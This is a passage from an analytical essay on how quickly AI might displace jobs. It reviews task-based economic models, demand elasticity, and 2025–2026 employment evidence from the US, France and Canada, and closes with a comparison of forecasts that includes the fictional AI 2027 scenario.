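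If AI took over the work of reorganising workplaces, delays would shrink most in unregulated office work, where they are already shortest. This would widen the gap between occupations, so job losses could look gradual on average across the whole economy while people in a few occupations lost their jobs quickly.

### Whether new firms could replace slow ones

Workplaces can change even if old firms do not, provided new firms take their customers. A firm founded in 2026 has no old procedures to replace and can organise itself around AI from the first day. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of this. It surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that younger firms were more likely to use AI, but it does not show that these firms are growing at the expense of others.

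Even a very successful new firm needs time to have much effect on employment. A firm that starts with 0.1% of a market takes about nine years to reach half the market if its sales double every year, and a little under six if they triple. A firm that runs on AI could grow faster because it would not have to find and train staff, and many such firms could enter at once. Each would still have to win customers and, in some industries, get a licence.

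Narayanan and Kapoor's history of self-driving cars bears on this objection, though they do not answer it directly. Cruise put its cars on the road more aggressively than Waymo, had worse safety results, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and the company had to sell it. Newcomers in dangerous businesses cannot simply skip the precautions that slow everyone else down. A newcomer in translation or bookkeeping has less to fear from a mistake, and Hanson's UberTool would presumably start with businesses like those.

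### Buying AI and reorganising around it

Firms are buying AI quickly. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up about twelvefold from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Growth from one quarter to the next slowed, however, from about 144% to about 47%. A factory owner in 1900 could not have increased his use of electricity twelvefold in a year without a great deal of building work.

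Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

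Revenue is better evidence than user counts, because many business customers pay according to how much they use. But it does not show how widely that use has spread. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers use $7,000 worth of AI every working day, and about 37,000 people using that much would account for Anthropic's entire revenue for the quarter. Anthropic surely has more customers than that, and more varied ones, but a small part of the workforce could still account for much of the growth.

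Surveys of firms show AI adoption rising steadily. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 17.3% said yes in November 2025 and 24.6% in late September and early October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes over the six surveys to early October, compared with 21–34% of smaller firms. The Bureau asked a narrower question before November 2025, so comparisons with earlier figures are misleading.

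The Census figure has been rising by about eight percentage points a year, while electricity's share of factory power rose by two to three points a year from 1900 to 1919. AI is spreading faster by this comparison, but the two figures measure very different things. The Census counts a firm as an AI user if it used the technology once in two weeks, whereas the electricity figure measures how much of the machinery ran on electricity.

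AI use within firms is often light. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms used AI. The Census Bureau found a much lower share, partly because its survey covered different firms and asked different questions. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues regularly used AI themselves, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

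The Census Bureau's supplementary questions produced similar results. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, 2.3% said it had raised it and 2.0% said it had lowered it. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, the share reporting no change was nearly the same, at 94.6%.

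*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the same supplement to separate buying AI from reorganising around it. Of the firms that used AI, 66% used it to help workers with their tasks. Firms that used it across more business functions, or that invested more in their operations to support it, were more likely to report that employment had fallen. Once Bonney and colleagues accounted for both, using AI to help workers with their tasks had no significant link with a fall in employment.

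This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main distinction, since giving staff an AI tool seems to have little effect on employment by itself. It is only a correlation, and firms that already planned to cut jobs may have been more willing to invest in AI. But it also suggests that some firms had begun reorganising, and cutting jobs in the process, within about three years of ChatGPT's release. Decades may be a fair estimate for the whole economy, but the firms that move first may change much sooner.

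Executives expect modest changes. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, they predicted that over the next three years, AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% on average and cut employment by 0.7%. Firms have predicted their own adoption of AI fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that by mid-2025, the share using AI was in line with what businesses had planned at the start of the year. But firms can predict whether they will buy a product within six months much more easily than what they will do with models that do not exist yet. The executives also gave their forecasts before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

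## How automating tasks turns into lost jobs

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect their firms to produce slightly more with slightly fewer people. But faster work can lead a firm to hire if lower prices bring in enough new customers. Whether a firm cuts or adds workers depends on how much of each job AI can do and how much more people buy when the price falls.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

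Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. An insurance claims handler, for example, reads documents, checks policies, phones customers and decides what to pay. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) summarises a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which automation reduces the demand for labour in the tasks machines take over, while new tasks can raise it elsewhere.

Automation can also make the remaining tasks more valuable. Popular measures of "exposure" to AI miss this because they add up the tasks AI could help with as if the tasks didn't affect each other. The blogger aleximas objects in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that in some jobs, as in cooking, one bad step spoils the result even if the other steps are done well. Economists call this the O-ring model, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

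*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to AI. Output is the quality of every task multiplied together, and the quality of each task rises in proportion to the time a worker spends on it. Suppose a worker divides the day equally between five tasks and AI takes over one. The worker now has 25% more time for each of the other four, which together contribute 1.25⁴, or about 2.4, times as much as before. Output rises even if AI does its task only 41% as well as the worker did, and the worker's pay may rise too. The assumption about time is generous, since few people would file a form 25% better with 25% more time. But a consultant who no longer has to make slides may well do better work for clients.

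### When faster work creates jobs

Suppose coding takes up 40% of a programmer's job and AI makes it ten times faster. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the labour needed for each unit of software falls to 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64 of its old level.

If the price falls in step with labour cost, customers buy more. The elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon), measures how much more: at ε = 1, a 1% lower price raises sales by about 1%. Sales grow to 0.64^(−ε) times their old level, and employment is sales multiplied by the labour needed for each unit:

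employment = 0.64 · 0.64^(−ε) = 0.64^(1−ε)

| ε | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.95 | 1.25 |

So the same tool can cut the number of jobs by a fifth or raise it by a quarter. In his keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan argues that because of this rebound, making engineers ten times more productive would not cut their number to a tenth. He also points out that coding was only about a third of the work to begin with, and the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. At that share, coding ten times faster makes an engineer only about 1.4 times as productive.

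In each of Narayanan's examples, people still did some essential part of the work. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted a decade ago that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years, but their numbers have grown. Employment of translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI translation came close to human quality nearly ten years ago.

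Rebounds can also end. Bessen (2019), in *AI and Jobs*, studied American textiles, steel and cars, where employment grew for decades alongside rapid technical progress and then fell. Demand was very elastic at first and later became inelastic. VoxEU's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment* explains why this pattern should be common. When a product is expensive, a price cut brings in many people who could not afford it before, but once most people have as much as they want, another cut adds few sales. American broadwoven textile mills employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011. Software may still have plenty of unmet demand, but we can't tell from its past growth how long that will last.

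The rebound in the table also assumes that labour is the only cost. If labour is half the cost and the other half stays the same, the price falls only to 0.82. Employment then drops to 0.86 even at ε = 1.5, and ε would have to be about 2.25 to keep employment from falling. Jobs could also disappear before the rebound creates others, because an employer can cut staff in a month, while customers may need years to find uses for cheaper software.

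### The last task

The employment formula works only while people still do part of the job. The next table assumes that AI does its share instantly and for free.

| Share of the work AI does | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 1 | 3.16 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once AI can do every task in an occupation more cheaply than a person, firms no longer need workers for it, no matter how much customers buy. In the right-hand column, employment peaks just before it falls to zero. The tenfold boom is unrealistic because it assumes that AI is free and that demand stays as elastic as the price falls, but the drop to zero doesn't depend on either assumption. Growing employment is therefore poor evidence that a job is safe from better AI, and steady progress in AI can lead to sudden job loss.

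*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) extends this to many jobs at once. A job stays human as long as AI cannot do at least one of its core tasks. If AI can do a share β of all tasks, and each job has τ (tau) core tasks drawn at random from them, AI can do a share β^τ of jobs. If each job has 20 core tasks, AI can do 1% of jobs when it can do 80% of tasks, 12% at 90% and 36% at 95%. If AI's share of tasks kept rising by five percentage points a year, almost two thirds of these jobs would become automatable in the final year, as the share rose from 95% to 100%.

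Progress may well slow when few tasks remain. Mertens and colleagues found that AI's failure rate on everyday written tasks halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If the share of tasks AI cannot do also halves every two and a half years, starting from 20%, the share of 20-task jobs that can be automated rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 60% over seven and a half years, which is fast but not sudden. This is only a rough guide, because a failure rate is not quite the same as the share of tasks AI cannot do. People who all do the same 20 tasks could still become replaceable at the same time, even if the share of automatable jobs rose smoothly across occupations as a whole.

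Employers' incentives make the change more abrupt. In an example from a post by aleximas, automating a task costs a firm $10 million. Suppose the firm employs 100 people at $60,000 each. If the task is one of twenty that take equal time, automating it saves at most $300,000 a year, and the firm would need at least 33 years to recover the cost. If it is the only task AI doesn't already do, the firm saves the whole $6 million wage bill and recovers the cost in 20 months. One reader of the post concluded that firms might ignore such a job until only one task was left and then automate it overnight.

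Firms can also automate consecutive tasks together. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a workflow in which automating a step is much more worthwhile if AI can do the neighbouring steps too. If AI can do only the middle step of three, somebody has to hand it the work and take it back. Once AI is good enough at all three, the firm can automate the whole chain at once. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that firms may have to automate several tasks at the same time, even when AI improves smoothly.

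However, the tasks that make up a job can change. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* criticises forecasts that cross tasks off one by one, because the remaining tasks can expand and new ones can replace those that disappear. Narayanan expects much of the effort in AI research to move from building systems to evaluating them. Such changes can postpone sudden job loss for a long time, but only as long as people do the new tasks better or more cheaply than AI.

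New tasks may also go to someone else. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows how a firm can keep a senior job while cutting the less expert job that used to include the automated task. Narayanan says that demand for programmers, whose jobs are limited to coding and debugging, began to diverge from demand for software engineers more than twenty years ago. Narrow jobs are most at risk in the task model, which is why aleximas worries more about long-distance lorry drivers than about management consultants, even though consultants score higher on AI exposure.

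### How far faster coding raised finished output

Programming offers the best test so far of how much speeding up one task speeds up a whole job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on their use of AI tools.

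The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of other developers at the company in the same month. It estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.46, which is less than the overall increase. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Output rose about threefold among the heaviest users but did not rise among light users. In software the company had written before 2022, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

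Three major AI models came out during the study, and developers who used AI did not clearly increase their output more than other developers after any of the releases. So few developers were still working without AI that this comparison could have missed a real effect. Output rose as developers used the tools more, but there was no sign that it changed suddenly when a better model came out.

The extra code doubled each reviewer's load, so the company automated much of the review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, though this is a crude measure of quality. The company made this shift within months, although Narayanan counts understanding and testing code among the work that AI is not compressing.

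There is no sign that doubling output per developer shrank the workforce. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, so the number of active developers grew by roughly half.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks AI's effect on output from lines of code to software that users can install. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compares each one who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted tools up to and including autonomous agents wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but released only 1.3 times as much software.

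Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next. At that value, extra code is of little use without more people to review and release it. If a stage normally produces 0.5% more when it receives 1% more from the stage before, even unlimited code would raise its output by only 26%. This limit disappears if AI also takes over all the later stages. We should therefore expect small gains in finished software while any stage still needs people, and these small gains don't show that the stage will always need them.

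At 1.3 times the output per developer, each release takes 0.77 times as much labour. If the price follows labour cost, jobs would fall by 12% with a price elasticity of demand (ε) of 0.5 and rise by 14% with an ε of 1.5. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in the main app stores, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months. This weakens the case for a rebound in consumer software, but it may not apply to programs that companies write for themselves, which the study leaves out. Quartz (2026) adds that code can take weeks or months to ship, so some of the missing releases may be late.

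### When AI costs less than a wage

Job losses could also be sudden even if AI improves gradually. An employer who can already use AI for a job may wait to do so until it costs less than the worker's wage, and many employers could reach that point at about the same time.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how much of its work a firm chooses to automate. The firm saves the difference between the wage, *w*, and the cost of AI, *c*, on each task it automates, but each further task is harder to fit into the business. With many competing firms, each automates a share (*w* − *c*)/*k* of its work, up to 100%, where *k* is how quickly the difficulty rises. If *k* is half the wage, firms automate 10% of the work when AI costs 95% of the wage, 60% when it costs 70%, and everything when it costs half. If *k* is only a twentieth of the wage, they automate everything as soon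 as AI is 5% cheaper than the wage. Slow organisational change corresponds to a high *k*, so making AI easier to install lowers *k* and causes firms to automate more suddenly as the price of AI falls.

The evidence on costs is mixed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on its main AI coding tool rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That is about $10,000 a year, far below an engineer's salary, so the price of AI does not explain why these engineers still have jobs. An AI that did the whole job would use much more computing. On the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, an agent that spent its full budget could cost more per successful project than a professional. Falk and Tsoukalas cite a report that Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI. This shows that one firm can make a large cut, but not that employers would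 make similar cuts across a whole occupation when the price of AI fell.

### Layoffs bunched in recessions

The idea that job losses bunch in recessions has the best historical support. *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2020) found that essentially all the job losses in the long decline of US middle-skill routine occupations, such as clerical and production work, happened during economic downturns. The jobs did not come back when output recovered, which was enough to explain why total employment recovered so slowly after recent recessions.

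Firms probably put off layoffs while business is good, because layoffs are unpleasant and reorganising disrupts sales. Suppose AI makes 2% of the jobs in an occupation unnecessary each year and employers cut none of them for five years. A recession could then remove nearly 10% of the jobs within months, even though AI had improved at a constant rate.

Narayanan and Kapoor examined companies that had blamed AI for layoffs, found that all of them were under financial pressure, and concluded that AI was a convenient excuse. They may be right, but Jaimovich and Siu's results would lead us to expect the same financial pressure when technology really does replace workers. A better test is whether the companies hire again once business improves. However, Jaimovich and Siu studied earlier technologies, and nobody yet knows whether AI will affect professional jobs in the same way.

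### Hiring freezes and firms that copy each other

Employers might cut jobs before AI can do them. A new hire may take a year or more to repay the cost of training, so a manager who expects AI to do the job in two years has a reason not to hire. A hiring freeze would immediately affect people looking for their first job. If 15% of staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, the workforce shrinks by 28% in two years without any layoffs.

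A laboratory milestone could affect jobs immediately in this way, because an announcement can change employers' expectations long before the technology changes their workplaces. This could happen even if those expectations were wrong, and even if Narayanan is right that products and reorganisation take years. However, a firm that stopped hiring too early would soon be short of staff.

The argument that companies will cut jobs in anticipation of automation so far rests more on reasoning than on measurement. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues were evidently not preparing to operate without most of their staff, though METR's report on Anthropic may have changed some minds since.

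The evidence that companies copy each other's job cuts is mostly anecdotal. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Rivals might make similar cuts if Block's success convinced them it was safe. They might also do so because investors expected it, whether or not Block's cuts worked.

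Falk and Tsoukalas mention Block, but in their model each firm's most profitable level of automation is the same whatever its rivals do. Firms facing the same costs would therefore cut jobs at the same time even if none of them copied the others, so a wave of similar layoffs is not proof of imitation.

Their model does show how such a wave could make everyone worse off. A firm that lays people off keeps all the savings, while other firms bear most of the loss from those workers' reduced spending. In one theoretical example with illustrative numbers, AI costs 30% of the wage it replaces, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost income. Competing firms then automate twice as much as would maximise their combined profits. If layoffs reduced spending enough to cause a recession, other employers might use the recession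 to make cuts they had been putting off.

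## What employment data show so far

American payroll records had shown no wave of AI layoffs by June 2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks a fixed group of firms that use ADP for payroll, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. It rose by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

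Only the youngest workers show a clear loss. Since 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the rest. If the exposed occupations had grown as fast as the rest, they would employ 110 young people for every 100 they had in 2022, but they employ 89, which is 19% fewer. The study's headline figure of 19% is this shortfall, not the share of young people in these occupations who lost their jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

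The gap affects too few people to show up in national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the exposed occupations in 2022. The jobs missing from this group therefore come to at most about 1.2% of the sample's employment over three and a half years.

### How researchers measure exposure

Payroll records do not show which workers' tasks AI has taken over, so researchers compare occupations by their exposure, meaning how much of their work AI could do. According to Brookings, several of the best-known studies combine exposure scores with employment records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly use scores from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-4 rate the tasks in the US Department of Labor's database. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require extra software, and 0 otherwise.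 An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four scoring 1, two scoring 0.5 and four scoring 0, has an exposure of 0.5.

An occupation can have a high exposure score even if no employer has bought AI for it, or if AI would help workers rather than replace them. The scores also reflect what people expected of models around the time of GPT-4, before agents could work unaided for hours. Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results with five other measures of exposure, with young people's employment falling by 10–13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

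Another kind of measure uses records of what people do with AI. The Anthropic Economic Index counts conversations with Claude by task and separates those in which the user hands over the work from those in which the two work together. In occupations where handing over work was one standard deviation more common than average, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. Working together with Claude had no clear link with employment in that age group and was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40.

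This is the best evidence in the study that AI contributed to the gap, because most other explanations don't account for a difference between the two kinds of use. However, Claude itself classified the conversations, and its users may not be typical of people who use AI at work.

### Fewer hires in France

French data show a similar divide in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, examined permanent contracts, the standard form of secure employment in France. The study used a language model to rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do, taking into account the need for expertise, physical presence and human contact. Translators, interpreters and journalists were among the most exposed.

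Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that by March 2026, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds had fallen by 28% since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The most exposed occupations were hiring about 75,000 fewer young people a year. AI cannot account for the whole decline, since hiring also fell in the least exposed occupations. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, and the gap between the most and least exposed was smaller for older workers, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

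The 28% fall in hiring of young people in exposed French occupations had a much smaller effect on the number in work, because fewer young people left their jobs too. Contract endings fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. Suppose a group of occupations used to hire 1,000 young people a year and lose 1,000. It would hire about 720 and lose 770 after the French changes for exposed occupations, and so shrink by about 50 a year. This helps explain why Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

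The fall in departures also makes the fall in hiring harder to interpret. When fewer people leave, employers have fewer posts to fill, even if they want as many staff as before. But people may be staying in their jobs because they see few openings elsewhere.

### Why the effect could appear in hiring first

American employers have also adjusted by hiring less. In the ADP data, the share of young workers leaving or losing their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, but a gap opened between the two groups in hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from a study by Hyman and colleagues, which found suggestive signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

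An employer who leaves a job unfilled pays no severance and keeps the people who already know the business. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest another reason, that AI can most easily replace knowledge that someone has written down. New graduates have plenty of this knowledge but little that comes from experience.

A general slowdown in hiring could produce some of the same pattern even if AI had no effect. Most people in their forties already have a job, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds depends on new hires replacing those who age out of the group. Exposed occupations depend even more on hiring at this age, because many require a degree and their recruits start work later. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that need no degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds, so late starts are unlikely to explain everything.

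### No broad effect in Canada

Canada has had a general slowdown of this kind. In the three months to November 2025, its hiring rate was 22% below its 2017–2019 average and its layoff rate was 9% below, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. Young Canadians could therefore struggle to find work even though layoffs were low.

Statistics Canada has found little evidence that AI contributed to this slowdown. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, compared occupations by their exposure to AI and by how well AI complements the people in them. Employment generally grew in all groups between November 2022 and December 2025. The agency's later study of youth hiring reached a similar conclusion, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Signal49's *AI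 on the Horizon* reports that Canadian businesses have hired less since chatbots became available, both for jobs exposed to AI and for jobs that are not.

These findings do not rule out a small effect. The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment had risen in highly exposed occupations since 2019, mainly because people without work found it harder to get hired. But ChatGPT came out three years later, so AI cannot have started that trend. Mehdi and Frenette also could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic recovery, rapid population changes or trade tensions with the United States.

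Canada may differ less from the United States than these studies suggest, because American household surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. In the American Community Survey, a large annual survey, employment of the youngest workers grew 2.2 percentage points less between 2022 and 2024 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and the 95% confidence interval for this gap includes zero. The gap in the ADP sample was 13.2 points over the same period.

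ADP's sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country. It also includes few firms with under ten employees, so it could miss young people who find work at small start-ups. The evidence of a gap at ADP's customers is good, but the size of the gap in the American economy is still uncertain.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and offshoring

Several other changes at about the time of ChatGPT's release could have hurt young people in office jobs. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which discouraged firms from expanding. Technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Remote work had also become normal, which made it easier to move jobs abroad.

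Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other ways. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. These figures come from firms that stayed in the sample from 2018.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
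| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Scope for remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates appear to matter very little. Occupations that suffer most when rates rise, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make physical goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

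Pandemic over-hiring explains the early part of the decline better than the later part. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed up to mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The fall had reversed the earlier rise by about November 2022, and the remaining 17 points took relative employment well below its starting level. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or computer occupations.

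Education is a bigger problem for the study, since adjusting for it halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the remaining 8 points are not statistically distinguishable from zero. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so the basic comparison is partly between graduate and non-graduate work. Recent graduates might be struggling because the pandemic disrupted their education. But graduate work is also the work AI does best, so adjusting for education may remove part of the effect the researchers are looking for. They treat the estimates of 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

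Offshoring is hard to rule out because the jobs that are easiest to do from another country are often the ones AI can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern in jobs usually done on site, such as bank teller and receptionist, which suggests offshoring and remote work are not the whole explanation. But Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job adverts, found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and falling employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as ADP data allowed and still found a link with AI. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data, and nobody has resolved it.

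Output figures also help test the explanations. Adjerad and Vermersch (2026), of the French statistics office INSEE, report that employment in computer programming has been falling for about two years in both France and the United States, mainly among young recruits, while the value the industry produces has been rising. If customers had stopped buying software, output should have fallen too. AI would allow firms to produce more with fewer staff, but a firm that hired too many people in 2021 could also do so by cutting those it didn't need.

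### Customer service

Customer support should show the effects of AI early, because the work is largely conversation and already happens on a computer. In ADP's records, employment of the youngest customer service workers also fell after ChatGPT's release, while that of older workers stayed fairly stable or grew, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University. Chatbots could have caused this, but companies could also have kept their experienced staff and placed all their new jobs abroad. The records cover only workers in the United States, so they can't show whether the jobs were eliminated or moved.

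### How soon statistics would show a shock

If a laboratory breakthrough caused sudden job losses, the first official figures would appear within weeks, but figures detailed enough to connect the losses to AI would take longer.

| Source | Latest data | Published or used | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian Labour Force Survey | October 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 6 days |
| ADP payroll study | June 2026 | August 2026 | about 6 weeks |
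| Banque de France study | March 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 6 months |
| American Community Survey, as used in the ADP study | 2024 | August 2026 | over 19 months |

Mass layoffs would be easy to see in monthly employment data. Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, October 2026* (2026) put employment at 21.1 million, down 4,700 from the month before. If 2% of these workers lost their jobs, the next survey would show a fall of about 420,000.

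A hiring freeze would be much harder to detect. Suppose it affected occupations that employ a tenth of Canadian workers, and that 15% of their staff normally leave each year. Even if employers replaced none of them, total employment would fall by only about 26,000 a month. It could take several months to distinguish this from normal survey fluctuations, and longer to identify the cause. Some of the young people affected would never appear in the unemployment figures, because they would stay at university or stop looking for work. The monthly surveys also sample too few people to give reliable results for one age group in one occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the main American household survey too noisy at that level of detail.

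Private payroll data are the best available compromise because they are both recent and detailed. A company like ADP could in principle publish figures by age and occupation every month, and the Stanford team has begun to release regular indicators.

### Looking for a break after a new model

If better models could suddenly displace workers, employment trends might change when one is released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues track the employment gap month by month, but they measure it from ChatGPT's release and do not test whether the trend changed when a later model came out. In the closest test, He and colleagues found no clear jump in programmers' output after three model releases, but they studied one company and did not measure job losses.

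In the Stanford figures, the shortfall in young people's employment was 15% in July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and 19% in June 2026, 11 months later. It grew by an average of almost half a percentage point a month over the first 32 months and a little under 0.4 points a month over the next 11. By this rough measure, the gap did not widen faster in the year when coding agents took over most of the programming at Anthropic and the company's progress sped up.

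This is evidence against the idea that a better model immediately causes job losses, at least for those released so far, but it is weaker evidence about their eventual effects. Firms adopt a model at different times, and new models now come out so often that their effects would overlap. Employers may also have stopped hiring because they expected better AI, in which case a model's effect would begin before its release. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms still use it only modestly.

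Employment data up to June 2026 reflect how employers responded to AI that left part of almost every job to people. More years of such data would improve estimates of gradual change, but could not show how employers would respond to AI that did whole jobs. If jobs disappear only when AI takes over their last task, the figures could look as they do now until shortly before a sharp fall.

The usual comparison might also miss such a fall, because it depends on some occupations being much less exposed than others, and a large enough advance could affect them all. If employment of young people then dropped by 30% in every occupation, it would fall from 89% of its 2022 level to 62% in the exposed occupations, and from 110% to 77% in the others. The gap between the two groups would still be 19%.

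## How sudden the transition could be

So far, even young workers in occupations exposed to AI have lost ground gradually. Whether that continues depends on whether AI progress accelerates sharply and, separately, on whether employers react within a few years or over decades. The table shows the four combinations, represented by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Arvind Narayanan, the AI researcher Ege Erdil and the economists Jones and Tonetti.

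| | Jobs follow within a few years | Jobs follow over decades |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress breaks sharply | Kokotajlo: AI automates its own research in 2027, and people lose jobs widely in 2028 | Narayanan: a laboratory might automate research soon, but workplaces go on adapting into the 2040s |
| AI progress stays incremental | Erdil: waves of job losses come first, and full automation arrives around 2040 | Jones and Tonetti: faster growth adds only 4% to output by 2040 |

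Narayanan doesn't predict a sharp break. He argues that jobs would change slowly even if one happened.

### Job losses in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account of a sudden transition. It tells the story of a fictional company called OpenBrain. The last two rows of the table come from the ending in which the AI race continues.

| Date in the story | At the company | In the job market |
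|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | It sells a cheap, capable AI agent | Junior programmers struggle, while people who can manage AI do very well |
| May 2027 | It keeps its two strongest models to itself | Officials expect some breathing room before job losses |
| July 2027 | It releases a cheap AI that is better than its typical employee | Firms almost stop hiring programmers |
| October 2027 | It has 300,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher | AI does 25% of the remote jobs of 2024, and unemployment has risen one point in a year |
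| Mid-2028 | It releases a superintelligent AI | People lose their jobs, and governments manage the change |
| Late 2029 | Robot factories spread around the world | Most people live on a basic income or only pretend to work |

In the October 2027 row, AI has already surpassed every human researcher, yet unemployment is still within its historical range. If a tenth of all jobs in 2024 were remote, AI would have taken 2.5% of all jobs. A one-point rise in unemployment would then mean that most of the people affected had found other work or stopped looking. Kokotajlo and Narayanan therefore agree that a laboratory milestone would not put everyone out of work at once, but they disagree about the two years after it.

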